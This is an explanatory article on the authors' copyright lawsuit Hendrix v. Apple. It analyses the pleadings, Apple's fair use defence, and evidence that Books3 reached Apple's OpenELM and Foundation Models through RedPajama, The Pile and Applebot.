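# The authors' lawsuit against Apple over books used to train its AI models

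## The lawsuit and the law it rests on

In *Hendrix v. Apple*, a group of authors accuse Apple of infringing their copyrights by copying their books without permission to build its AI models. Two of them began the suit on 5 September 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. On 2 November 2026 the authors filed an amended complaint, the document that sets out their accusations and the remedy they seek. They filed it under seal, which keeps some or all of the text from the public, but Keller Rohrback, a law firm that represents them, outlines it on its case page, *Apple Intelligence*. No court has yet ruled on whether Apple infringed any copyrights.

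The accusations concern two families of large language models, which are programs that produce text. OpenELM is a set of four small models that Apple released in April 2024 and describes as non-commercial research models. The Apple Foundation Models (AFM) run inside Apple Intelligence, the AI features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers. The authors allege that Apple trained both on Books3, a dataset of pirated books. They allege that it also obtained books from shadow libraries, websites such as Library Genesis that host copyrighted works without permission, and through Applebot, Apple's program for copying web pages. In the November complaint, they add an accusation that was not in the 2025 version. They allege that Apple bought print books and scanned them in a programme called Project Borders, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say*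 (2026), an item in a book-trade newsletter. They also allege that Apple then kept the copies in permanent private libraries for future models.

The plaintiffs seek statutory damages, which the Copyright Act sets per work and an owner can claim without proving actual loss; compensatory damages for losses they can prove; whatever Apple gained; and lawyers' fees. They also ask the court to permanently order Apple to stop the conduct (a permanent injunction) and to have the infringing models and the copies in Apple's libraries destroyed. They seek all this on behalf of a nationwide class of copyright owners whose registered works Apple allegedly used. A few plaintiffs can sue for such a group only if the court certifies it, which it has not yet done.

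### How three suits became one

The first two plaintiffs were Grady Hendrix, a horror writer in New York, and Jennifer Roberson, a fantasy author in Arizona, according to Publishers Weekly's *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (2025). In their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), they each named one book, Hendrix's *My Best Friend's Exorcism* and Roberson's *Sword-Bound*, and added that Apple may have infringed others.

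On 9 October 2025 Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, professors at the State University of New York, filed a second suit. It concerned two popular science books, *Champions of Illusion* and *Sleights of Mind*, according to MacTech's *Chicken Soup for the Soul sues Apple, other companies* (2026). They soon asked the court to consider treating the suit as related to the Hendrix case, according to *Martinez-Conde seeks related case status with Hendrix v. Apple* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation. Tasha Alexander (the pen name of Anastasia Grant), who writes the Lady Emily novels, filed the third suit on 22 October. She accused Apple of downloading pirated copies and so displacing and diluting the market for authors' work, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With AI Copyright Lawsuit Filed by ‘Lady Emily’ Author* (2025) reported.

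Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers merged the three lawsuits on 14 November 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Interim Co-Lead Counsel* (2026). After the judge chose lead lawyers, the authors filed a consolidated complaint on 13 February 2026. Its four named plaintiffs are Hendrix, Roberson, John Hornor Jacobs and Eboni McKinnon, who writes as Kianna Alexander. Tasha Alexander, who is a different person, and the two professors are not named plaintiffs, but they could still belong to the class if the court certifies one that covers their books.

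Apple (2026) answered on 30 March that its use of books was fair use and that the authors are entitled to nothing. It also argued that the case could not go forward as a class action, because questions of ownership, licensing, market harm and damages would differ from one book to the next. In April the two sides proposed 1 November 2026 as the deadline for changing the complaint or adding parties, in their *Joint Statement Regarding Proposed Case Schedule* (2026). That day was a Sunday, and the authors filed on the Monday. The named plaintiffs had still been the same four in June, when the parties submitted a *Joint Statement Regarding Updated Proposed Case Schedule* (2026).

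The "first amended" complaint is the November filing, though some websites give that label to the February document. Their mistake makes Apple's answer look like a reply to accusations that the authors didn't make until seven months later.

### How training copies text

A large language model begins as a program with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Training adjusts these weights. The developer's software takes a passage from the training dataset, the collection of text the model learns from, and has the model assign a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) The software then shifts the weights a little to make the word that actually comes next in the passage more probable. Before training, the model gives nearly every word in its vocabulary about the same chance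 of following "the cat sat on the". After a huge number of these adjustments, a few sensible words get most of the probability.

The developer keeps and distributes the model's weights. The largest OpenELM model has about three billion of them. A finished model generates text without retrieving stored books, although models can memorize some passages closely enough to reproduce them.

Copying starts well before that point. To train on a book, a developer first has to get its text into a file, by downloading or scanning it. Cleaning and filtering the collection normally produces further versions. Software then converts the words into numbers and stores them, and the training machines load those numbers into memory, sometimes several times. Under US law, a digital file that holds the text of a novel is a copy of the novel, just as a photocopy is, even if nobody ever reads it.

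Hendrix and Roberson's 2025 complaint alleges four separate uses of the books. It says Apple copied Books3 to train OpenELM and copied it again to train the Foundation Models. It also alleges that Apple used datasets containing unlicensed works to train classifiers, small models that rate scraped web pages for quality, and that it kept everything it had gathered for future models. All four allegations concern what Apple put into its systems or kept on its servers, so the authors do not have to show that an iPhone ever displayed text from their books. What the models write matters mainly for deciding whether it competes with those books.

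The *Class Action Complaint* says that a model's weights are "entirely and uniquely derived from the protected expression" in the dataset and that every response imitates that expression. These claims are advocacy and go too far as a description of the technology. Training also picks up grammar, facts and word frequencies, which nobody can own, and a dataset may include text that is free of copyright or that the developer has licensed. Apple denied the consolidated complaint's account of training as far as it concerned Apple's own models, but agreed that developers train such models on datasets of many billions of words and that it had done so with OpenELM and AFM.

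### What the authors have to prove

The 2025 complaint made one legal claim, direct copyright infringement under section 501 of the Copyright Act, and the claim has not changed since. The US Supreme Court gave the standard test in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). A plaintiff must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work.

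Plaintiffs prove ownership mostly with documents. For an American work, the owner generally has to register the copyright before suing, and a certificate obtained within five years of publication counts as evidence that the copyright is valid unless the other side rebuts it. Proving ownership is manageable for four plaintiffs, but it could become a large part of the case with a class of thousands, where some authors have signed rights away to publishers or let them lapse.

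The Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, and a company can infringe that right without meaning to. If Apple's infringement was wilful, as the authors allege, statutory damages can be much higher. The authors must also prove that Apple copied their particular books. Roberson, for example, needs proof that Apple copied *Sword-Bound*, and proof that it trained on pirated books in general would not be enough.

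Apple listed eleven defences, and five of them aim at one of these two elements. Apple argues that some registrations may be invalid and that some of the material may be in the public domain. It also argues that copyright may not cover other passages because they are stock elements of a genre or ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways. Apple says any copying of protected expression was too slight to count, because the average audience for the models would not recognise it. That argument concerns what comes out of a model, while the authors' claim is about what went in, so it only partly addresses their claim. Apple also pleads that it had an express or implied licence, and that some claims come too late. It offers these defences "to the extent" that the facts support them, which is normal at this stage because lawyers list every defence they might need and risk losing any they leave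 out.

The defence that Apple puts first, and spends its opening pages on, is fair use. This is the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It works differently from the defences aimed at ownership or copying, because it can defeat the claim even if the authors prove both elements in full. The party that relies on it ordinarily carries the burden of proof, though Apple did not concede that it bears the burden on any of its defences. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to consider:

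1. *The purpose and character of the use.* Commercial copying counts against the copier, while a transformative use, one that serves a new purpose or gives the work a new character, counts in the copier's favour.
2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* Novels and other creative writing get stronger protection than factual writing.
3. *The amount taken.* Copying a whole book weighs against fair use more than copying a paragraph does, although courts have accepted complete copies where the purpose called for them.
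4. *The effect on the market.* This covers harm to the value of the original or to its potential market, including lost sales.

A judge weighs these factors together, without a formula, and does so separately for each use of a book. A court might excuse training on a novel and still hold Apple liable for downloading the file from a pirate site, or for storing it for years afterwards. The authors therefore have a good reason to plead each use separately.

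### What a complaint and an answer are worth as evidence

Almost everything publicly known about this case comes from pleadings, which state each side's position but don't prove it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it once the plaintiffs have had a chance to investigate. A court can punish lawyers who sign without that basis. But no witness has sworn to the accusations in this complaint or been cross-examined about them.

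Plaintiffs use the phrase "on information and belief" for weaker claims, which they have reason to think are true but don't know directly, often because the other side has the proof. In the *Class Action Complaint*, Hendrix and Roberson alleged outright that Apple trained OpenELM on Books3, based on Apple's own research paper and the public documentation of a dataset the paper named. But they alleged only "on information and belief" that Apple had "likely" used Books3 for the Foundation Models. They used the same phrase when alleging that Applebot had brought in books from shadow libraries, and that Apple kept a permanent library of what it had collected.

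Hendrix and Roberson drop that qualifier in their complaint. In one paragraph, they describe Books3 as a likely part of the training data for the Foundation Models. In the next, they write "It follows that Apple trained its Foundation Language Models" on their books, but that follows only if Apple did use Books3.

Parts of an answer can bind the party that files it. Under Rule 8, a defendant responds to each allegation in the complaint by admitting it, denying it, or pleading that it lacks the knowledge to do either, which has the effect of a denial. The plaintiffs no longer have to prove what the defendant admits. Apple admitted that it trained OpenELM on the "Books" part of RedPajama, an open training dataset, and that RedPajama included a dataset "sometimes referred to as 'Books3.'" Apple pleaded lack of knowledge about whether the plaintiffs' own titles are in Books3, so the plaintiffs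 still have to prove that.

Most of Apple's admissions are narrower than they appear. Where the authors quoted Apple's research papers, Apple typically admitted that the words appear there but denied the authors' reading of them. Apple answered only one paragraph of the complaint, the one identifying it as the defendant, with a plain "Admitted." When Apple admits a fact that hurts it, the court can treat that fact as settled, but the authors can still contest Apple's statement that OpenELM is a non-commercial research model.

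The amended complaint filed in November replaces the earlier one and calls for a new answer. Once a new answer replaces the old one, admissions in the old one usually stop being conclusive, but the authors can still offer them as evidence, and Apple would have to explain any change of position. Apple's March answer contains nothing on Project Borders because the authors had not yet raised it.

The new complaint may well have stronger evidence behind it than the old one. After Apple answered, the case moved into discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. By November, the authors' lawyers had probably seen internal records that they could only guess at in 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell which accusations draw on such records. The court has agreed to keep some details of the scanning programme sealed, according to The Publisher.

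## How pirated books reached Apple's OpenELM research models

The authors' best-documented accusation is that part of OpenELM's training data came from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books, by way of two datasets, Books3 and then RedPajama. The people who built those datasets have described in print where the books came from, and Apple has admitted that it used data from RedPajama to train OpenELM.

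### From Bibliotik to Books3

Bibliotik is a private tracker, a members-only site whose users download files from one another's computers. Shawn Presser, an independent machine-learning developer, turned a copy of its contents into Books3, a collection of plain-text books. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) states that Books3 came from Bibliotik. Presser is one of the paper's twelve authors, so the account comes partly from the person who made the collection.

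EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, assembled The Pile, a training dataset, from 22 sources. Books3 makes up 101 of its 825 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues wanted whole books because long texts help a model keep track of what came many pages earlier and tell a coherent story. In a follow-up paper, *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), Biderman, Bicheno and Gao put the number of books at 196,640 and confirm that The Pile contains all of Books3. They also warn that the makers of Books3 have not fully disclosed how they collected and processed the books, so outsiders can't trace the path of each file.

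Hendrix and Roberson's *Class Action Complaint* quotes Presser as saying that Books3 represents "all of Bibliotik" and that "we almost didn't release the data sets at all because of copyright concerns." In its answer, Apple said it lacks knowledge about Presser and the making of Books3. Books3's origin in Bibliotik is therefore documented but not admitted by Apple. Presser's testimony would probably be enough to prove it.

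### The "Books" file in RedPajama

In 2023 Meta described the data used to train its language model LLaMA but didn't release it. Together Computer, which trades as Together AI, worked with several universities to recreate the data for anyone to download, and called the result RedPajama. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* that Meta's data included two collections of books, Books3 and one from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly out of copyright. They included both and removed near-duplicates, but later took Books3 down because of "copyright issues".

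Together AI's launch announcement for RedPajama described the dataset's "Books" part as "a corpus of open books", which suggests books that anyone may use. But an archived page from the same month named Books3 as part of the dataset, according to James, Brown and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by four authors suing Together Computer over RedPajama. The page was on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. If the allegation is right, Apple's researchers could have learned what "Books" contained by reading the dataset's page.

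The programmer Simon Willison examined the dataset on the day of its release and reported in *What's in the RedPajama-Data-1T LLM training set* (2023) that "Books" was a single 100-gigabyte file. Its first 300 entries were all Project Gutenberg books, starting with the King James Bible. Those entries, which make the file look harmless, aren't representative of it. The Gutenberg collection that RedPajama used takes up only about 11 gigabytes in The Pile, according to Gao and colleagues. The other 89 gigabytes or so must come from another source, and Books3 is the only other source of books that Weber and colleagues name.

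Hendrix and Roberson therefore overstate slightly when they call the "Books" part a copy of Books3, because only about nine-tenths of it came from there. The two collections together total about 112 gigabytes, so roughly a tenth of the text seems to have been dropped, most likely as duplicates. Removing duplicates normally leaves one copy of each book, so a title in Books3 is very likely, though not certain, to be in RedPajama too. A search of the file would show whether a particular book is there.

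### What Apple trained on it

The four OpenELM models have about 270 million, 450 million, 1.1 billion and 3 billion weights. Apple released them on 24 April 2024, and three hours later Willison (2024), in *24th April 2024*, pointed readers to Apple's notes on the training data. The release included the weights, the training code, the logs, versions of the models saved partway through training, and variants trained further to follow instructions.

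*OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about how large each layer of a language model should be. These models pass text through a stack of layers, which are usually all the same size. Apple's researchers made the layers near the input smaller and the later ones larger, and their 1.1-billion-weight model scored 2.36 percentage points higher on one set of tests than OLMo, a rival of similar size trained on twice as much text. They also described their training data so that other researchers could repeat the work, and the writers suing Apple drew most of their case on OpenELM from that description.

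The paper's table of training data gives the number of tokens from each source. The entries add up to about 1,784 billion:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 665 | 37.3% |
| Dolma (code, Reddit posts, academic papers and other text) | 580 | 32.5% |
| The Pile, without duplicates | 207 | 11.6% |
| RedPajama, "Books" | 26 | 1.5% |
| RedPajama, five other parts | 306 | 17.1% |

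"Books" accounts for about one in 70 training tokens. That small share still contains a very large number of books, and copyright law treats each one as a separate work. The share may matter more when a court considers how much Apple needed the books.

Apple's researchers may well have copied the figure of 26 billion from Weber and colleagues without measuring their own files. Apple's numbers for all six parts of RedPajama match the published counts exactly, even though Apple's software skipped short passages. If the researchers did copy the figure, it confirms which dataset they meant but isn't independent evidence of what was in their copy.

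Apple trained each model on about 1.5 trillion tokens, less than one full pass through the collection. If the software drew evenly from every source, it left out roughly one passage in six. That gap is unlikely to help Apple with any particular book. Training used stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, and an average Books3 title would fill more than 60 of them, so the chance that a whole book was left out is close to zero. Downloading the file had also already copied every book in it, whether or not the book was used in training.

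On the Hugging Face page for the 3-billion-weight model, Apple repeats the list of sources and asks users to check the licence terms. Together Computer's dataset documentation, *RedPajama-Data*, likewise refers users to the licences of the parts they use. Both companies left users to work out whether they had permission. Apple's notice shows that its researchers knew licences could be an issue, but it doesn't show whether they had looked into the licence for Books3.

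### The Pile as a second route

Apple may have received the same books twice, because Mehta and colleagues list a "deduplicated" version of The Pile as well as RedPajama, and the original Pile contains all of Books3. Bloomberg Law reported that Tasha Alexander's separate lawsuit named The Pile, RedPajama and a web dataset called C4 as sources of pirated books that Apple had acknowledged using. Hendrix and Roberson's 2025 complaint used The Pile mainly to explain what Books3 was, and based its claim about OpenELM on RedPajama.

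The evidence for this second route is good but incomplete. Apple's paper documents that the company used a version of The Pile with duplicates removed. The two papers on The Pile's contents describe only the original, so we can only infer that Apple's version still contained Books3. The inference is reasonable because software that removes duplicates is meant to keep one copy of each text, so Books3 would be missing only if someone had deliberately removed it.

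Books3 makes up about 12% of the original Pile. If removing duplicates shrank every part of the Pile equally, Books3 would account for about 25 billion of the 207 billion tokens that Apple lists for the dataset. Books from the Pile and RedPajama would then make up nearly 3% of OpenELM's training data, about double the share from RedPajama alone.

A second copy would also help the authors, because a title no longer in RedPajama could still have reached Apple through The Pile. Apple's answer doesn't settle whether this happened. Apple pleads a lack of knowledge about EleutherAI and The Pile, which sounds odd because its own researchers listed The Pile among their sources. But the paragraph Apple was answering dealt with the dataset's origin and contents, and Apple could have used The Pile without knowing either.

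### What Apple admitted and what it left open

Apple's two main admissions are that it trained OpenELM on RedPajama's "Books" and that RedPajama included Books3. Together, they do not quite amount to an admission that Apple trained OpenELM on Books3. Apple did not say that Books3 was in the "Books" part or that its own copy of RedPajama contained Books3, and it denied the rest of the paragraph in which it made the second admission.

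Public records fill in most of that missing information. The clearest is *defunct book subset*, in which Hugging Face staff member polinaeterna edited RedPajama's page. The edit replaced the description of the books with a notice that this part of the dataset was no longer available because of reported copyright infringement in the Books3 data it contained. It also deleted the part's only download link, which led to a single file on Together's server. Anyone who had used that link had therefore received Books3 along with the Gutenberg books. Apple could have avoided training on Books3 only by removing it first or by assembling its own "Books" collection without it.

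Hendrix and Roberson allege outright that their own books are in Books3, and Apple says it doesn't know whether they are. This should be one of the easier disputes to resolve, because Books3 is searchable text and either side's experts can look for a passage from *My Best Friend's Exorcism*. Apple could also search its own copy, if it still has one.

Apple also qualified its admission about "Books" by calling OpenELM "a non-commercial research model that is not part of Apple Intelligence", a description it repeats throughout the answer. Martinez-Conde and Macknik had alleged in their suit that OpenELM was one of several models that make up Apple Intelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* (2025). Apple released OpenELM in April 2024 and announced Apple Intelligence in June, which fits its account but doesn't rule out that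 the two projects shared data. If Apple is right, its admission covers a set of free research models and nothing in its phones, and the authors need separate evidence that Books3 also trained the Foundation Models. The research label also matters to Apple's fair use defence.

### When Apple made its copy

Hugging Face offered Books3 as a standalone dataset until October 2023, when it posted a notice calling it "defunct" because of reported copyright infringement. Hendrix and Roberson wrote that RedPajama's documentation described a script that fetched Books3 from Hugging Face while assembling the RedPajama dataset. They concluded that anyone who used "Books" for training before October 2023, including Apple, must have copied Books3.

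If Apple used the script, it must have made its copy before the removal, because afterwards the script would have had nothing to download. The cutoff may have been even earlier, because Hugging Face held only a description of Books3 and a link to the download, Gizmodo reported. The Eye, an online archive, hosted the dataset and took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group.

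But Apple didn't need the script, because it could have downloaded Together's ready-made file. The link to that file, which contained Books3, stayed up for roughly six months after Hugging Face had withdrawn Books3 itself. After the separate Books3 page had gone, polinaeterna proposed withdrawing the link too, or having Together republish the file without Books3. The proposal dates from about autumn 2023, judging by the neighbouring entries in Hugging Face's list of discussions. Together's team wanted to look into it first, and the change went through only around April 2024, according to the file history in Together Computer's *RedPajama-Data-1T*.

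Pirate sites and file-sharing networks also offered Books3, according to Martinez-Conde and Macknik's *Class Action Complaint*, so the October removal doesn't show when Apple got its copy without evidence of how Apple got it. The public record does narrow the date to a window of about a year. RedPajama came out on 17 April 2023, and Apple must have had the data by about 11 April 2024 because its largest model took 13 days to train.

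Apple's argument that some claims are too late is unlikely to defeat a claim over the RedPajama copy. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and Hendrix and Roberson filed less than two and a half years after RedPajama first appeared. The consolidated complaint, which also names Jacobs and McKinnon, was also filed within three years. The argument could be stronger against a copy of The Pile, which EleutherAI introduced in December 2020 and which Apple might have downloaded years earlier.

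The exact date of the download could also affect whether any infringement was wilful. A team that downloaded "Books" in May 2023 might say it had relied on an announcement about "open books", though the paper on The Pile had already named Bibliotik as the source of Books3. That excuse would be much harder to make for a team that downloaded the file in early 2024, after Hugging Face had publicly withdrawn Books3 over copyright, or for one that downloaded it earlier but began training only after the withdrawal. Apple pleaded that it lacks knowledge of the removal dates, but its download and training logs, if it kept them, would record when it copied and used the file.

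## What is known about the data behind Apple Intelligence

Apple published a table of the datasets used to train OpenELM, a research model. For the Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple Intelligence, it has described the training data only by type, without naming the public datasets. The plaintiffs therefore have to rely much more on inference about these models, and their argument depends largely on whether Apple chose training data for its product models the way it did for its research models.

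### Three generations of models

Apple described the first generation of Apple Intelligence models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a paper it released on 29 July 2024. The paper covers two models. The larger, AFM-server, runs in Apple's own cloud service. The smaller, AFM-on-device, has about 2.7 billion weights, which makes it small enough to run on a phone.

Apple trained AFM-server in three phases. The core phase used most of the computing power and 6.3 trillion tokens. The second phase used another trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code and less bulk web text. The third used 100 billion tokens in passages of up to 32,768 tokens, so that the model could handle long documents. The total of 7.4 trillion tokens is about five times what Apple used for each OpenELM model.

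Apple made AFM-on-device by pruning a separate model with 6.4 billion weights, not by cutting down AFM-server. It trained that separate model with the same recipe as AFM-server, then used 188 billion tokens to work out which parts of the layers to remove. It then trained the pruned model on 6.3 trillion tokens by distillation, a method in which a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model's predictions as well as from the text. The teacher's top guess for the next token counted for 90% of the target, and the actual next token counted for 10%.

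Distilling a model still uses the training data, although Apple might argue that the distilled model learned from another model and not from anyone's book. The teacher model makes predictions about passages in that data, so Apple's machines had to load those passages again. If a novel was in the core mixture, Apple probably copied it for all three models: AFM-server, the 6.4-billion-weight model and the one for phones.

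In its answer to the lawsuit, Apple admitted that the on-device and server models of each version share a recipe. The authors conclude that both were trained on the same texts. A shared recipe doesn't strictly prove that, but Apple's 2024 paper describes a single dataset for the two models, so evidence about one should mostly apply to the other.

According to its *Tech Report 2025* (Apple, 2025), Apple roughly doubled the main phase of training for the second generation, to 13.4 trillion tokens for the server model and about 14 trillion for the on-device model. It also stopped pruning and instead trained the on-device model directly, expanded it into a larger teacher model with another trillion tokens, and then redid the last tenth of the on-device model's training using the teacher. Later phases added images, more languages and passages of up to 65,000 tokens.

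Apple announced a third generation of models in June 2026, in a post on its machine-learning site. There are five, one of which generates images. Apple gave no token counts and promised a technical report for later that summer.

### Which models the suit covers, and where Google comes in

The 2025 complaint was about OpenELM, the two models in the July 2024 paper, and the small classifiers that Apple used to filter web pages. The November 2026 complaint may be broader. In their outline of it, the authors' lawyers at Keller Rohrback call the Foundation Language Models the technology behind Apple Intelligence and don't limit the accusation to one generation. The claim that Apple kept books for future models isn't limited to one generation either.

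Apple says that it custom-built the 2026 models "in collaboration with Google" and that they power an entirely new Siri. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, the cloud models are Apple's own, refined with data from Google's most advanced models. They are therefore not copies of Gemini, Google's own family of models.

Apple's partnership with Google in 2026 doesn't affect the claims about its earlier models, because those claims concern whether Apple copied books without permission to train a model in 2023 or 2024.

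Google's role could complicate a claim about the third generation of models. Apple can train a model on text generated by Gemini without copying the books used to train Gemini, and the authors' only legal claim is that Apple itself made copies. Apple says that all five models started from "a common initial foundation", but it hasn't explained what Google contributed to that foundation. If Google supplied a part that was already trained, the authors would have trouble holding Apple directly liable for Google's copying.

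But Apple still did part of the work itself. It wrote that it had scaled up its own pre-training, and it listed its own data sources, including publicly available information and open-source data. If that data contained the authors' books, their claim would be much the same as for the earlier models.

### Licensed data

In both 2024 and 2025, Apple named three main sources of text: data licensed from publishers, "publicly available or open-sourced" datasets, and pages collected by Applebot.

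The *Class Action Complaint* points out that Apple called the licensed data "limited" and didn't use it in the core phase. Apple's 2024 paper supports this. It says Apple added publishers' data in the second and third phases because it was a natural source of long, high-quality documents. Those phases account for 1.1 trillion of the 7.4 trillion tokens, and the licensed data was only part of that.

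If the paper is accurate, the authors can infer that any books Apple's records show in the core training phase of the 2024 models came from a public dataset or the web, not from the licensed datasets. Some of those books could still have been lawful to use, such as novels whose copyright has expired.

Apple was more specific about the second generation of models, writing that it had trained them to handle long passages partly on "licensed books". It didn't name the publishers or the titles. In its answer to the complaint, Apple said that it had licensed data from publishers but didn't know whether any of those agreements were with the plaintiffs or other members of the class. A licence would be a complete defence for the books it covers, so Apple has a strong reason to look for one.

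By June 2026 Apple's description had changed to data "licensed or purchased from third parties". "Purchased" could refer to the print books that the authors accuse Apple of buying and scanning, or just as easily to ready-made datasets, so the new wording proves little by itself.

### The argument that Books3 was among the public datasets

Apple's 2024 paper gives few details about the public datasets. Apple wrote that it chose high-quality ones "with licenses that permit use for training language models" and removed personal information from them. The plaintiffs infer that Books3 was one of these datasets, for two main reasons.

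AI developers use "public" to describe data that anyone can download, whether or not the people who wrote the books in it agreed. According to the 2025 complaint, Meta trained its Llama models on Books3 and called it a "publicly available dataset", and EleutherAI described The Pile, which contains Books3, as "open source". Apple called OpenELM's training data "public datasets".

The other reason is that Apple already had the books from its work on OpenELM, so it did not need to find or download anything new.

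The point about language is right, but it shows only that Apple's phrase could include Books3. The phrase also covers many other datasets, including most of what Apple used for OpenELM. The authors overreach when they write that it "should be read to mean" pirated works, because Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books are publicly available too.

Apple's possession of a copy is better evidence. A company that has used a dataset is much more likely to use it for another model than a company that never has. How much more likely depends on how closely the OpenELM researchers worked with the product teams, which Apple hasn't disclosed. A company might well let researchers use data that its lawyers would keep out of a product for hundreds of millions of phones, particularly after Hugging Face withdrew Books3 over copyright in October 2023. Apple admits that it trained the first Foundation Models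 before the July 2024 paper, but it hasn't said when training began, so it could have chosen the data before or after the withdrawal.

Apple's statement about licences also counts against the authors. Nobody had a licence to offer the copyrighted novels in Books3 for AI training, so if Apple used the dataset, the statement was wrong. That could have been an honest mistake, because people who compile datasets often attach a licence to the whole collection, and an engineer who checked only that licence might have thought it was enough. As the authors note, a compiler can't license books that belong to someone else. Apple was careful at least about code, listing the open-source licences it accepted, but it gave no such list for text.

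Apple's training for long documents is weaker evidence that it did not use Books3. Apple wrote that most of its training documents were much shorter than 32,768 tokens, and it added licensed data and machine-written questions and answers to the final phase. If Apple had been willing to use Books3, it would have had nearly 200,000 long documents available. But it could have used both, and Books3 would have been too small to change the typical document length, since RedPajama's whole "Books" part would make up only about 0.4% of the core phase.

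The authors also allege that Apple keeps its datasets secret partly because of bad press over its use of YouTube captions from The Pile. That is possible, but a company might also keep its training data secret for commercial reasons.

Apple has previously disputed that its consumer AI features rely on these datasets, according to *IA : Apple citée dans une plainte sur des livres piratés (oui mais…)*, an article in the French technology publication iPhoneAddict about a separate suit. By this account, Apple may have used The Pile in its research but not in Apple Intelligence.

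The inference is plausible but unproven on the public evidence. It gives the authors good grounds to demand Apple's records, but it would be a weak basis for a verdict. Their lawyers' outline of the November complaint no longer has the word "likely" in this accusation. The change could reflect documents Apple has handed over, or just how lawyers summarise a case on a website.

### What Apple admitted about books

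In its answer, Apple admitted that "the datasets used to train certain AFM models contained books or portions thereof." This is its most important concession about Apple Intelligence because it rules out the simplest defence, that the models never learned from books.

But Apple didn't say which books they were, where they came from or which generation of models used them. The admission would be true if Apple had used Books3, but also if it had used only the licensed books it had already disclosed in 2025, or only books that were out of copyright. "Portions" could even mean sample chapters that Applebot found on publishers' websites. So the admission confirms that the data included some books, but it only slightly raises the odds that they were pirated.

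Apple also pleaded that it lacked enough knowledge to admit or deny the allegations about "specifically named datasets". As with its plea about The Pile, Apple may have meant only that it didn't know what was in datasets other people had built. If it meant that it didn't know whether or how it had used them, a judge could refuse to accept the plea, because Apple could easily check its own records.

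Apple came closer to a denial elsewhere in its answer, in response to a paragraph about the terms that "people in the AI industry" use. In the 2025 complaint, that phrase is part of the argument that the Foundation Models' data probably included Books3. Apple repeated its admission about books, said it did not know what people in the industry say, and denied the rest of the paragraph. If the paragraph still concluded that Books3 was probably in the data, Apple denied that conclusion. But a general denial of a paragraph with several claims in it is much weaker than a plain statement that Apple did not train the Foundation Models on Books3, and Apple's answer contains no such statement.

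### Applebot and the late opt-out

Apple admits that Applebot has crawled the web since about 2015 and that Apple used the results to train its foundation models. For most of that time, the crawler's public purpose was to find pages for Siri and for Spotlight, the search tool on Apple's devices. By 2025, Apple said the crawl spanned hundreds of billions of pages and supplied a significant portion of its pre-training data.

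Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell each crawler which parts of a site to stay out of. A crawler's operator can ignore the file, but Apple says that Applebot obeys it. If a site has instructions for Google's crawler but none for Apple's, Applebot follows the instructions for Google's, according to Apple's support page *About Applebot*.

Since about June 2024, website owners have been able to block Applebot-Extended in their robots.txt file, which tells Apple not to train its general-purpose models on pages collected by its crawler, Applebot. Applebot-Extended is not itself a crawler, and a site that blocks it can still appear in search results. The arrangement evidently confused people, because Apple rewrote its documentation in April 2025 to explain the difference, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs* (2025).

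Before June 2024, website owners could keep pages out of Apple's training data only by blocking Applebot altogether, which also removed their pages from Apple's search features. Few owners had a reason to do so because, the authors allege, Apple had crawled websites for nearly nine years before disclosing that it intended to train AI on the results. They add that many large publishers had opted out by August 2024, too late to affect the first models.

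The authors are almost certainly right about the timing. Apple published its paper on the finished models in July 2024, the month after the opt-out began. An opt-out can keep a page out of later training runs, but it doesn't change a model already trained on that page. The authors also allege that Apple kept the pages it had collected before the opt-outs. Apple says it caches crawled pages to avoid fetching them again, but it doesn't say how long it keeps them.

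Most of this is a grievance for website owners, and it helps novelists only if their books were on the pages that Applebot copied. The 2025 complaint cites a 2024 paper by George Wukoson and Joey Fortuna, who found that filtered web datasets contain a disproportionate amount of text from commercial news and media sites. That finding supports the claim that Apple's crawl took in copyrighted journalism, but it is not evidence about books.

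### Could Applebot have collected pirated books?

The authors connect the crawler to books by arguing that shadow libraries are on the open web, that a crawler like Applebot can reach them, and that part of Apple's data therefore came from them. In 2025 they offered no record of Applebot visiting a shadow library.

Apple's main reply, that Applebot respects robots.txt, doesn't answer the accusation about pirated books, because a pirate site's operator writes that site's robots.txt. The reply may satisfy a newspaper, which controls the file on its own site. But Grady Hendrix can't use robots.txt to keep a crawler away from an illegal copy of his novel, and a pirate site that allows crawlers doesn't give Apple any right to the books.

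In *Applebot model training and individual privacy rights*, another support page, Apple says that Applebot does not crawl sites that require a login or sit behind a paywall. That would keep it out of a members-only site such as Bibliotik, but not out of a shadow library that lets anyone download. Applebot may still crawl some paywalled pages, however. In *About Applebot*, Apple tells publishers how to mark such pages, says they can still appear in search results, and directs publishers to Applebot-Extended to keep them out of training.

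The way Apple processed web pages is a better reason for doubt. In 2024 it extracted text with Safari's reader mode and a similar tool, both of which pick out a page's main article. Shadow libraries mostly offer books as downloadable files, often PDFs or e-books, so a system built for articles would be more likely to collect a shadow library's catalogue than the books in it.

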